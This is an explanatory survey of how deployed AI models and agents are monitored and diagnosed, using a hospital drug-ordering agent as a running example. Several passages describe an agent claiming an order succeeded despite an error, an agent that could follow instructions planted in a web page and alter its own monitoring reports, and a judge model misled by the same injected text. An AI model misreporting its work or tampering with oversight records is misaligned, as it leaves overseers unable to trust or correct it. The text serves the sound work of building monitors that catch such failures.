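Drift matters to a hospital mainly if the model becomes less accurate. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared drift and accuracy directly for PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. Their reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner. They then tested the unchanged model on images from two hospitals with different scanners. For each of these two hospitals, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images and calculated how many times larger the shift was than normal variation within the reference images.

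| Measure | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by two common distance measures | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlated features | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by 0.03 to 0.05 |

Every drift measure would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but only one had a problem. The model did slightly better at the hospital with the larger shift, as measured by Mahalanobis distance.

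Guan and Zhou had more success using the model's confidence. At the hospital where accuracy fell, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, while at the other they stayed clearly separated. An indicator based on this confidence closely tracked the loss of accuracy without needing correct answers for comparison. However, the study covers only one model and two shifts, because each hospital's 20 batches came from a single scanner. The indicator would also miss a model that became wrong while staying confident.

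Other data support the point that drift can be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) sorted shifts by their measured effect on a model for tabular data. With samples of 1,280 cases, chance could explain a fall in accuracy of up to about 4.8 percentage points, so the study counted only larger falls as harmful. After the shift, accuracy fell by 83.5 points on one dataset but rose by 9.5 points on another, which covered people's incomes.

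A shift in a model's input data can deserve an engineer's attention before it does any harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses to decide which chronic patients need a nurse's follow-up. Clalit monitored the model's 48 inputs and found a real change in one of them. The account suggests that this input had too little weight to matter much, but that the same change in a more important input could have altered patients' scores.

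*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-step method intended to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by measuring disagreement.

1. During training, the last layer of the model learns a range of plausible answers for each input.
2. On batches of familiar data, D3M samples many sets of alternative answers. For each batch it records the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers.
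3. In use, D3M calculates the same number for a new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values. About 5% of batches from unchanged data will then cause a false alarm.

If a shift brings in cases on which plausible versions of the model disagree, at least some of those versions must be wrong. If they still agree, the shift is more likely to be harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including hospital records used to predict death within 14 days, and report few false alarms from harmless shifts. But their proof depends on assumptions about the shift. If a new treatment changed which patients survive but not how patients look on admission, the predictions would become wrong without any change in the inputs or the disagreement.

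### Classifiers and judges that read an agent's work

Many failures of language-model agents have no simple numerical sign. For example, an agent's note to a hospital ward may be misleading even though every field in the trace is valid. Operators find such problems with classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, or judges, which are language models that receive the trace and a written description of what to look for. An engineer can change a judge's rule by editing its instructions, while changing a classifier usually requires new examples. However, a classifier usually takes much less compute to run on every action.

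Both kinds return a score or a verdict, and a judge can add reasons, which help a reviewer find the relevant step. But a judge can also give convincing reasons for a wrong verdict. It reads whatever the agent read, so a web page with planted instructions may mislead both. If the judge and the agent use similar models, they may also share other mistakes.

In the pharmacy case, a judge that read only the agent's trace would probably find nothing wrong. A few lines of code can compare that trace with the gateway's record. Judges are more useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the agent understood which drug the ward wanted.

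Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes for monitoring the company's own production system, Gemini. Their published error rates come from test sets with a much larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic. An operator can't use those rates alone to estimate what share of live alarms would be correct.

### Checks against later outcomes

An outcome check compares a system's output with what happened. For the missing order, the check could be a lookup in the pharmacy's list or a nurse's confirmation that the drug arrived. For a predictive model, the monitor compares the model's error rate since release with its error rate before release.

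*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) formalizes this kind of alarm. The monitor tracks the model's running risk, which measures its errors over time, and sounds an alarm when that risk rises too far above its original level. An improvement in accuracy, such as the one at Guan and Zhou's second hospital, would therefore not trigger it. The method also limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, not just for each test.

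Outcomes can be hard to get. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting faults in medical AI, concludes that outcome checks are better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring because they require correct answers to compare against. Clalit's model predicts hospital admissions over the following year, so some of its mistakes take a year to appear. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a nurse's visit keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the prediction will look like a false alarm in the records.

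Tracking only one measure of accuracy can also hide a problem. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* examined a model that predicts dangerously low blood glucose. For patients whose readings tended to be above the normal range, the AUROC rose, but the model caught a smaller share of the low-glucose events.

Despite these problems, outcomes can reveal deterioration in a model that is still running normally. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a risk model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time, and that a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* attributes such drift mainly to changes in the patients and changes in how common the predicted outcome is. The second kind of change can make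 alarms less reliable even if the detector works as before.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which 100 are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Each day it produces

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about one in 112. If each takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 840 hours of work a day. In general, if a share π of actions is faulty, the monitor catches a share s of them and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are correct is

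πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, 100 of them faulty, and raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Catching all 100 faulty actions would add only ten true alarms, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. Guan, Chen and Pan's best text monitor had a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 6% on unfinished responses. At those rates, the same million actions would produce 95 true alarms and 59,994 false ones.

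False alarms can also cause people to miss true ones, because a reviewer who has dismissed many alarms in a row may not look closely at the next. *From model failure to system harm* reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

Staged checks reduce the problem by applying a second test only to the actions the first one flags. The table assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently.

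| Arrangement | Faulty actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check: catches 90%, false alarms on 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks with these rates | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three checks with these rates | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| A loose first check (99% and 5%), then a strict second one (95% and 0.1%) | 94 | 50 | 65% |

Each extra check misses some faulty actions, because an action is flagged only if every check flags it. The last arrangement avoids most of this loss by using a very sensitive first check and a strict second check that removes false alarms. It catches more faults than the single check and leaves about 12 hours of review a day. The second check can be slow and expensive because it runs on only about 5% of the actions. Kramár and colleagues save money in a similar way by combining probes with a language model.

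The gain depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If the second check reads the same log and shares the first one's weaknesses, it might wrongly confirm half of the false alarms instead of 1%. About 5,000 false alarms would then remain, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A second check is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence.

Grouping alarms can also help, because faults often come in clusters. If the agent places 100 drug orders in an hour and all succeed, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about one alarm. After the pharmacy renamed the field, all 100 orders would fail, and a monitor that catches 90% of failures would raise about 90 alarms, far more than chance would explain. The leukaemia laboratory's rule of five samples in a day uses the same idea. But grouping delays the response to the first failure and may hide a fault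 that affects only one patient.

For drug orders, the hospital could combine the 60-second rule with a lookup. When the timer runs out, the monitor would search the pharmacy's own list and alert the pharmacist only if the order is missing. This would prevent most of the two false alarms a day caused by late receipts, and the hospital would still learn of a missing order about a minute after the agent's message.

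## Finding which part caused the failure

When the 60-second rule raises an alarm, the hospital knows that an order is missing but not yet whether the model, the connecting software, the network or the pharmacy is at fault.

### What fails in practice

Knowing which faults are common helps a diagnoser decide where to look first. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular open-source agent projects. They removed entries unrelated to faults, first with keywords and then with a language model, GPT-4.1, which left 13,602. They sampled 385 of these, and two researchers read each one, developing categories of fault, symptom and cause as they went.

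| Root cause | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema mismatches | 28.0% | One component produces data in a form that the next can't use |
| Dependency drift | 21.9% | A software library changes and breaks code that relies on it |
| State management complexity | 14.1% | Components disagree about the agent's stored state |
| Model interface instability | 11.6% | A model provider changes how programs must call its model |
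| Error propagation failures | 8.0% | Error messages get lost, or lose detail, between components |
| Configuration ambiguity | 4.2% | Components interpret the same setting differently |
| External API instability | 3.3% | An outside service changes its interface |
| Five other causes | 8.9% | For example, missing passwords or outdated documentation |

The counts behind these shares add up to 361, although the sample had 385 faults.

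The pharmacy case combines two of these causes. The renamed field is an example of external API instability, and the code that discards error messages is an error propagation failure.

None of the categories covers a model that reasons badly. This may be partly because developers mostly report and close bugs they can fix in code. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, one said that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong. Faults that nobody notices never reach a bug tracker. The sample also contains 234 faults from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications, so a hospital's own mix of faults could be quite different.

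Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied the programs that give agents access to tools through that protocol. They used labels and keywords to narrow 59,702 closed discussion threads from 473 projects to 4,649 about faults. They then chose the 200 projects with the most fault reports, kept the threads containing terms specific to the protocol, and read all 2,016 of them. They confirmed that 833 described faults that occurred while a server was running. Tool faults made up 23.0% of these, data and schema faults 17.6%, and state and configuration faults about 17%.

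One of their categories, which closely matches the pharmacy case, covers faults in passing on a tool's result, including servers that report success when the tool has failed. Of the 55 server developers who answered a survey, 67% had encountered faults in this category. However, fewer than 5% of the developers invited took part, and those who had struggled with faults may have been more likely to reply. The shares of the 833 threads aren't estimates of how common each fault is either, because the researchers deliberately chose projects with many reports.

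Both studies found many faults where components exchange data. A diagnoser who examines only the model's text would miss most of these faults.

### Matching symptoms to known faults

The quickest way to diagnose a failure is to look up its symptom in a record of past faults. IBM's autonomic managers did this with lists of known symptoms. The diagnoser describes the symptom in a fixed vocabulary, finds the causes that produced it before, and checks the most common one first.

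Shah and colleagues calculated how strongly symptoms and causes go together in their sample. For a symptom X and a cause Y, the confidence of the rule "X suggests Y" is

confidence = (faults with symptom X and cause Y) / (faults with symptom X).

| Symptom | Most common cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when installing libraries | Dependency drift | 93% (26 of 28) |
| Errors when building the software | Dependency drift | 56% (18 of 32) |
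| Odd behaviour by the agent | State management complexity | 50% (12 of 24) |
| Errors when calling the model | Model interface instability | 45% (10 of 22) |
| Exceptions that no code handles | Error propagation failures | 42% (19 of 45) |

An engineer who sees an installation error should check the libraries first. The other rules are much weaker, and anyone who stopped at the first suggestion would often repair the wrong part.

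In the pharmacy case, the method would probably mislead the engineer. The program raised no exception, so the closest symptom in the table is odd behaviour by the agent. The engineer would therefore check the agent's stored state, which was working correctly. A lookup can only suggest where to start, and it works best for common faults that produce obvious errors.

### Linking tests to possible faults

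A more systematic method starts from a graph that connects each available test to the faults that could make it fail. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2024) developed such diagnostic graphs for the software self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. One test might check whether the camera and the laser scanner detect the same obstacle. If they disagree, either could be wrong, but comparing each with the radar may show which.

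The hospital could build a small graph for its ordering agent. The graph would list the possible faults and the tests, and mark which faults each test can reveal.

| Test | Faults that would make it fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send a correctly formatted test order straight to the ordering service | The service is down | Pass |
| Send a test order through the connecting software and look for it in the pharmacy's list | The service is down, or the connecting software sends a bad request | Fail |
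| Give the connecting software an error message and see whether it passes the message on | The connecting software discards errors | Fail |
| Give the model an error message and see whether it reports the failure | The model misreports errors | Pass |

The diagnoser then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results. The first test rules out the service, so the failure in the second test must come from a bad request. The failure in the third test has a separate cause, the code that discards errors. The fourth test rules out the model. An engineer who had run only the first two tests would have found only the bad request.

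This reasoning assumes that a test always fails when the fault is present. Tests of a language model are less reliable, because the model may handle one error message properly and misreport the next. Suppose the engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model misreports errors, and that a model with this fault would still pass the test 20% of the time. If a sound model always passes, then after one pass the chance that the model is faulty is

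(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2%.

Antonante and colleagues give algorithms for certain and uncertain tests, and algorithms that learn from data. They recreated several realistic failures in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, in a driving simulator. They report that their monitors performed better than the comparison methods and added negligible computation.

The main weakness of such graphs is that somebody has to draw them. If they leave out a fault, the diagnoser will either fail to explain the test failures it causes or attribute them to a listed fault that causes the same tests to fail.

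### Comparing failed and successful runs

A diagnoser who has no list of faults can compare the failed run with earlier runs that worked. *BIFROST* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how reliability engineers do this with system logs. They look for sequences of events that depart from past patterns, read individual events for clues about the cause, and use the component named in each entry to locate the fault. The researchers trained a language model to represent logs at these three levels. It improved on existing models' detection scores by about 10% on average and on their scores for locating the cause by about 18%. They tested it on logs from supercomputers, a data-processing system and a machine-learning platform, which are more regular than the work of an AI agent.

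For the missing drug order, the comparison would go as follows.

1. The engineer finds a recent order for the same drug that succeeded.
2. The agent's two traces contain the same steps, so the comparison moves on to the gateway's records.
3. Both requests use the field name `drug_code`, but the service accepted the first and rejected the second.
4. The request hasn't changed and the result has, so the engineer asks the pharmacy what it changed between the two dates.

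The first difference between two runs of an agent is often harmless. The model might check the patient's record twice in one run and once in the other, or phrase the same request differently. Comparing the failed run with many successful ones helps, since a difference that also appears in successful runs probably didn't cause the failure. An operator who has kept only failed traces to save storage can't make this comparison.

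### Replaying a run with one part changed

Comparison finds differences that occur with the failure. To test whether one of them caused it, an engineer can repeat the run and change only the part that differed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use this idea to define the cause of a failure in a system of several cooperating agents. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

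Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the cause.

The hospital could replay the failed order against a test copy of the ordering service, so that no patient receives a double supply. The likely results are below.

| Part changed | The order exists | The message to the ward is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| The connecting software uses the new field name | Yes | Yes |
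| The connecting software passes on the error | No | Yes, if the model reports it |
| A different model runs the agent | No | No |

The last row is evidence that the model didn't cause the failure, because another model given the same misleading reply would also report a success. The two middle rows show why it is hard to name a single cause, since either change makes the message to the ward true. Choosing the earliest mistake as the cause would pick the outdated field name and ignore the code that discards errors, which would still be there at the next interface change.

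The definition also assumes that an agent made the mistake. If the connecting software caused the failure and the log doesn't list it as an agent, the correct answer isn't among the choices.

A single replay proves little because a model can behave differently each time. If the unchanged run succeeds half the time, one success after a change could easily be chance. The changed part almost certainly matters if the unchanged run fails nine times in ten and the changed run fails only once in ten. Repeating a long task many times can be expensive, which is one reason people have tried to find the cause by reading the trace instead.

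### Language models that read traces

A language model can read an agent's trace in seconds, much faster than a person can. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of organising the reading.

- All at once: the model receives the task and the whole trace, then names the agent and the step at fault.
- Step by step: the model receives the trace one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
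- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

For a trace of 64 steps, reading the whole trace at once takes one call to the model, reading it step by step takes up to 64, and binary search takes six. A model that reads step by step can stop at an early, harmless mistake because it hasn't seen how the run ended. In a binary search, if the model picks the wrong half even once, it can no longer find the step that caused the failure.

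All three depend on what the trace contains. A language model given only the agent's trace of the failed drug order could still name a step, because it is instructed to, but its answer would be a guess.

### Whether the record can identify the fault

Some records can't identify the fault, whoever reads them. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995) gave a precise way to check for this in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, a paper on systems that move from state to state as events occur. Let obs(w) be the record that a run w leaves. A fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that

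for every run s that ends with f, and every continuation t of at least n events, every possible run w with obs(w) = obs(st) contains f.

This definition requires that, within a fixed number of events after the fault, the record rule out every explanation in which the fault did not occur. It lets the diagnoser wait a limited time for more evidence, whereas Ferrando's condition for a sufficient observation concerns a verdict at one moment.

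Four different histories could have left "status: ok" in the agent's log.

| History | Agent's log | Gateway's record | Reply delivered to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order succeeds | "status: ok" | Accepted | No error |
| The connecting software discards the error | "status: ok" | Rejected | No error |
| The model receives the error and claims success anyway | "status: ok" | Rejected | Error |
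| The model claims success without sending an order | "status: ok" | No request | None |

No fault in this table can be diagnosed from the agent's log alone, because a successful order leaves the same record. Waiting doesn't help if the later entries are the same too. The gateway's record rules out the successful order and reveals an order that the agent never sent. But it can't distinguish the second history from the third, so the hospital wouldn't know whether to repair the connecting software or replace the model.

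Recording the reply as it reached the model would distinguish these two failures. The software that assembles the model's input can do this without relying on the model's own account. If the error message is missing from the recorded reply, the connecting software lost it, and if the message is there, the model made a false claim. This requires one extra event per tool call and is probably the most useful addition the hospital could make to its log.

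The evidence must also arrive within a fixed number of events, n. If the only other evidence is a nurse's phone call, the agent might handle three more orders before the call or three hundred. No fixed n is enough, so the fault isn't diagnosable, even though someone will eventually notice it. If the gateway always writes its record before it forwards the reply, the evidence is available within an event or two.

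To apply the definition, engineers need a description of every possible run. They can write one for connecting software with a few dozen states, but not for a language model, which can produce almost any text. A practical compromise is to treat the model as a closed box and record its exact inputs and outputs. The record can show that the model was the faulty part, but not why it behaved as it did.

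### How accurate automatic attribution is

To measure how well language models find faults in traces, researchers need failed runs whose causes they know. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and resolved those by discussion.

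The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the failures of Magentic-One, a carefully built system with longer logs, the best accuracy for the step was below 9%. These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, so current models may well do better.

*TRAIL* (2025), another benchmark for finding errors in traces, allows for more than one cause per failure. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces, or nearly six per trace. Each error has a location, a category, supporting evidence and a level of impact. A list of errors is more useful to an engineer than a single cause, because a run with six errors may need several repairs.

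Researchers in 2026 have worked on both the methods and the labels. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes turning the log into a graph of causes before looking for the faulty step. AgenTracer, one of the rival methods it discusses, is a smaller model trained on replays in which one step was changed.

Some benchmarks are labelled by experts, while other, larger ones are labelled automatically. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces 289 expert-labelled cases and allows more than one reasonable explanation of what went wrong. It also questions the larger benchmarks, since programs may label complicated logs incorrectly.

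Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, uses deliberately created failures, so nobody has to judge what caused them. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, each with a known agent, step and type of error.

Inserting errors makes the labels much more certain, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Tests that insert a single error into an otherwise sound run also leave out failures that need two faults, like the missing drug order. Yu and colleagues found similar gaps between the faults that testing tools simulate and those that occur in real AI systems. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weaker evidence about real failures than the number of cases suggests.

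For now, the hospital should treat an automatic attribution as a lead for an engineer to check. Even a method that identifies the right agent only half the time can save work if it shows which lines it relied on, since checking a few lines takes less time than reading the whole trace.

### What text and structure reveal

A trace contains text, such as error messages, and structure, meaning which operation started which and when. In *Log-based vs Graph-based Approaches to Fault Diagnosis*, Nguyen and Lajnef (2026) tested how much each contributes to diagnosis. They used 7,863 traces from a distributed file system in which engineers had deliberately caused 13 types of fault, such as deleted data or a disconnected server.

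The study compared four programs. The simplest counted how often each message appeared. BERT, a small language model, processed the text of the events. A graph network received only the structure and timing. A hybrid added BERT's output for each event to the graph. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found. A perfect score is 1.

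| Program | Detecting that something is wrong | Naming the type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Message counts | 0.858 | 0.688 |
| Text only (BERT) | 0.934 | 0.630 |
| Structure only | 0.870 | 0.074 |
| Text and structure | 0.978 | 0.798 |

Structure alone was enough to detect a problem but almost useless for identifying it. The graph network named the right fault in 10.7% of cases, compared with about 7.7% for random guessing. A slow server and a damaged file can both interrupt an operation at the same point, and only the message text distinguishes them. Adding structure to the text still improved both detection and identification considerably.

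Counting identified faults better than BERT did, which is a good reason to try simple methods first. On a second set of logs, from a supercomputer, counting scored 0.933 at detection, compared with 0.736 for BERT and 0.941 for the hybrid.

Nguyen and Lajnef trained each program on a single split of the data, so small differences may be due to chance. Their traces also come from file servers and contain far less free text than an agent's traces. But their finding is still relevant to OpenTelemetry's default, which leaves out messages, arguments and results and so keeps mostly structure. A hospital that follows the default may keep enough data to detect a fault but not to identify it.

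### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problem to three separate bugs in the software and hardware that run the model.

| Bug | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers for some users of the model Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September |
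| Wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips, called TPUs | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates programs for the chips | 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared from the choices | Reversed for one model on 4 September and another on 12 September |

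The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared their load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour 16% were affected. Complaints rose sharply that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change, which had seemed harmless. Some users were affected worse than these overall figures show, because once one of their requests had reached a wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too.

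The bugs overlapped, which made it hard to match symptoms to causes. Different users saw different problems at different rates, and some saw none, so the reports looked like random variation. Anthropic's own tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls protected users by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, but this also withheld examples the engineers needed to reproduce the bugs.

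The compiler bug had a longer history, beginning in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes vanished and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different levels of numerical precision. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault, which made a fast method for finding the most likely words sometimes give completely wrong results.

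This fault was hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Engineers made progress with a form of replay in which one part is changed. They ran a small piece of the code on ordinary processors instead of TPUs and got the right results, which pointed to the TPU software.

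The diagnosis changed as the work went on. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added another model to the list of those affected on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes. Engineers also rolled back the new code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never managed to reproduce the compiler bug on that model.

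The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check most of it. It is still believable where it reflects poorly on the company, including its admission that it relied too heavily on noisy tests and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. With a dated list of changes and a record of which servers handled each request, engineers could have compared complaint rates between groups of servers. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the live system and build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

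## Whether diagnosis should run inside or outside the monitored system

An outside view of a system can be good for detecting a failure but poor for explaining it. The users who noticed that Claude's answers had got worse, for example, could not have traced the problem to Anthropic's servers and compiler.

A check runs inside the monitored system if it is part of the same program or model, and outside if it is a separate component that observes the system through its interfaces, records or effects. Server and network engineers have built and tested both kinds.

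### Rainbow and the case for outside

Programs have traditionally handled faults internally, for instance with code that retries a failed operation. *Rainbow* (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) argues that such code is expensive to build, hard to change, and usually handles only local faults. It favors moving detection and repair into separate components, which engineers can change without rewriting the system, reuse in other systems, and add to old software whose source code they don't have.

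The framework, also called Rainbow, models the whole system as a graph of components and connections. In one example, groups of web servers answer requests from clients, and Rainbow is meant to keep response times short.

1. Probes measure response times, server load and network bandwidth.
2. Gauges combine the measurements and update the model.
3. An evaluator checks the model against rules, such as a maximum response time for each client.
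4. If a client waits too long, Rainbow checks the load on its server group and adds a server if the load is too high. Otherwise it checks the bandwidth and, if that is too low, moves the client to another group.
5. Effectors carry out the change.

An overloaded server and a poor connection both cause slow responses, so choosing between the two repairs requires a simple diagnosis. A check inside the client would show only that the response was slow.

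When Garlan and colleagues applied Rainbow to a videoconferencing system, they could reuse the framework and the probes for load and bandwidth, but they had to write new effectors because the system had no components in common with the previous system.

### The industrial trial

Cámara, Correia and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System*, later applied Rainbow to DCAS, a commercial program from the Portuguese company Critical Software. DCAS collects data from devices at renewable energy plants and already had internal code for coping with slow devices. Three developers who knew neither system removed this code and wrote rules in Rainbow to do the same job.

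Preparing DCAS took 145 hours, and adapting Rainbow to it took another 91. More than half of the 145 hours went into probes and effectors, mainly because the developers had to rework DCAS so that these could access the right data. Rainbow therefore still needed sensors inside DCAS, even though it controlled the system from outside. Cámara and colleagues add that installing probes and effectors requires the source code if a system has no suitable interfaces, which weakens the case for using outside controllers with old software.

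The team then simulated 100 streams of data and delayed a quarter of them by two seconds for ten minutes. Throughput fell from 200–250 requests per second to 50 or fewer. The original DCAS did not recover until the delay ended, but the final Rainbow version recovered after about 200 seconds.

The improvement came from new rules that started more worker processes sooner. An earlier Rainbow version, which copied the original rules, also failed to recover during the delay. A developer could presumably have written rules like the new ones inside DCAS, so the result doesn't show that an outside controller is inherently faster.

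The trial is better evidence that outside rules are easier to change. In the original system, the relevant code was spread over eight classes, and Critical Software estimated that tuning it for a new site took about two person-days. Changing the rules in Rainbow took minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Some people who had worked on Rainbow and DCAS also took part in the study, though not in the programming.

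The wider view also let Rainbow measure the number of requests completed per second, which was what the operators cared about. DCAS had inferred its performance from the growth of its internal queues. But the developers left some decisions inside DCAS, such as how to rank slow devices, because moving those decisions out would have added complexity.

### Gray failure

A system can pass all its own health checks while its users see it fail. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe this problem from their experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where they believe it lies behind most incidents. Let S be the verdict of the system's own observer and Aᵢ the verdict of its i-th user, which may be a person or another program. A gray failure occurs when

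S = healthy, and Aᵢ = unhealthy for at least one i.

The full set of cases looks like this.

| | No user sees a problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system's checks pass | Normal operation, or a fault with no visible effect yet | Gray failure |
| The system's checks fail | Early warning, or a false alarm | A failure that both sides recognise |

The missing drug order falls in the top right cell. The agent's log reported success, but the nurse had no drug.

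In one Azure incident, a faulty driver cut virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, off from the network. The machines kept sending heartbeats, the regular messages that show a machine is still running, because these travelled through the host computer rather than the broken connection. The compute manager therefore registered them as healthy, and nothing happened until a customer complained.

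The check failed because it used a different path from the one customers relied on. This does not support observing from outside, since the compute manager was already outside the virtual machine, and Huang and colleagues suggest reading performance counters inside it as a remedy. Hospital staff would learn just as little about drug orders from a daily message confirming that the agent is running.

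Users can also notice faults that no single component can see. Suppose a service splits each task into m requests, and each request passes through one of n network switches at random. If one switch silently drops some of its traffic, the probability that a task uses that switch at least once is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ.

With four switches and 20 requests, the chance that at least one request passes through the faulty switch is 99.7%. The fault could delay nearly every task, yet the neighbouring switches would keep sending traffic to the faulty one because it hasn't stopped completely.

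Finding the faulty switch is harder than noticing the delays. At Azure, a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine by cutting it off from its disk, and the compute team's detector might then attribute the crash to the compute software. The teams blamed each other because nobody had clear evidence. Engineers have since located many such faults by collecting disk errors from many machines and comparing them with a map of the network.

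Huang and colleagues propose running diagnosis in an independent layer outside the core system but connected to it. A layer too close to the core may observe too little, and if it is too close to the users, retries and other protections may hide a fault until late.

### Turning callers into observers

Components that call a failing service often receive useful error messages. Huang, Guo and colleagues built Panorama to collect these messages (*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, 2018). They point out that developers usually write code to handle an error, for example by retrying, but not to report it elsewhere.

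Their example is an outage of ZooKeeper, a program that other programs use to coordinate their work. Its lead server kept exchanging heartbeats, but clients could no longer write data. Cassandra, a database that depended on ZooKeeper, received repeated timeouts but had no way to share this evidence of the failure.

Panorama's analysis tool inserts small pieces of reporting code where one component calls another. Each report records the time, the component that observed the problem, the component it concerns, that component's apparent health, and what the observer was doing. A separate Panorama process beside each component stores the reports, exchanges them with other Panorama processes concerned with the same service, and combines them into a verdict.

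In tests on 15 real gray failures, Panorama detected each within seven seconds, while existing detectors found only one within five minutes. It slowed the programs by less than 3%.

The developers first tried to get the same information by reading log files. They moved most of the work to hooks because each program logged events differently and the logs often lacked the necessary details. Hooks can also give misleading results when an intermediate program accepts a request and stores it for later. The caller then gets a success response even if the final service has failed, so the analysis tool has to recognise such arrangements.

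A hook in the hospital's connecting software could have reported the pharmacy's rejection before the next lines of code discarded it. But Panorama assumes that all components trust each other. An AI agent may follow instructions planted in a web page, and if it can change the code around it, it could also change the reports.

### Failures that turn into plausible text

An ordinary program that receives an error usually stops, retries or returns nothing, but a language model may write a convincing account based on the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls this a fail-plausible failure and describes four cases from a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. In one, a logging fault saved an error page where the agent expected news. The model then wrote an analysis, unsupported by the page, of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it out as a routine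 digest.

The agent ran about 40 scheduled jobs, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while these checks reported no problem. A person found about 70% of these failures by looking at the output. They had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

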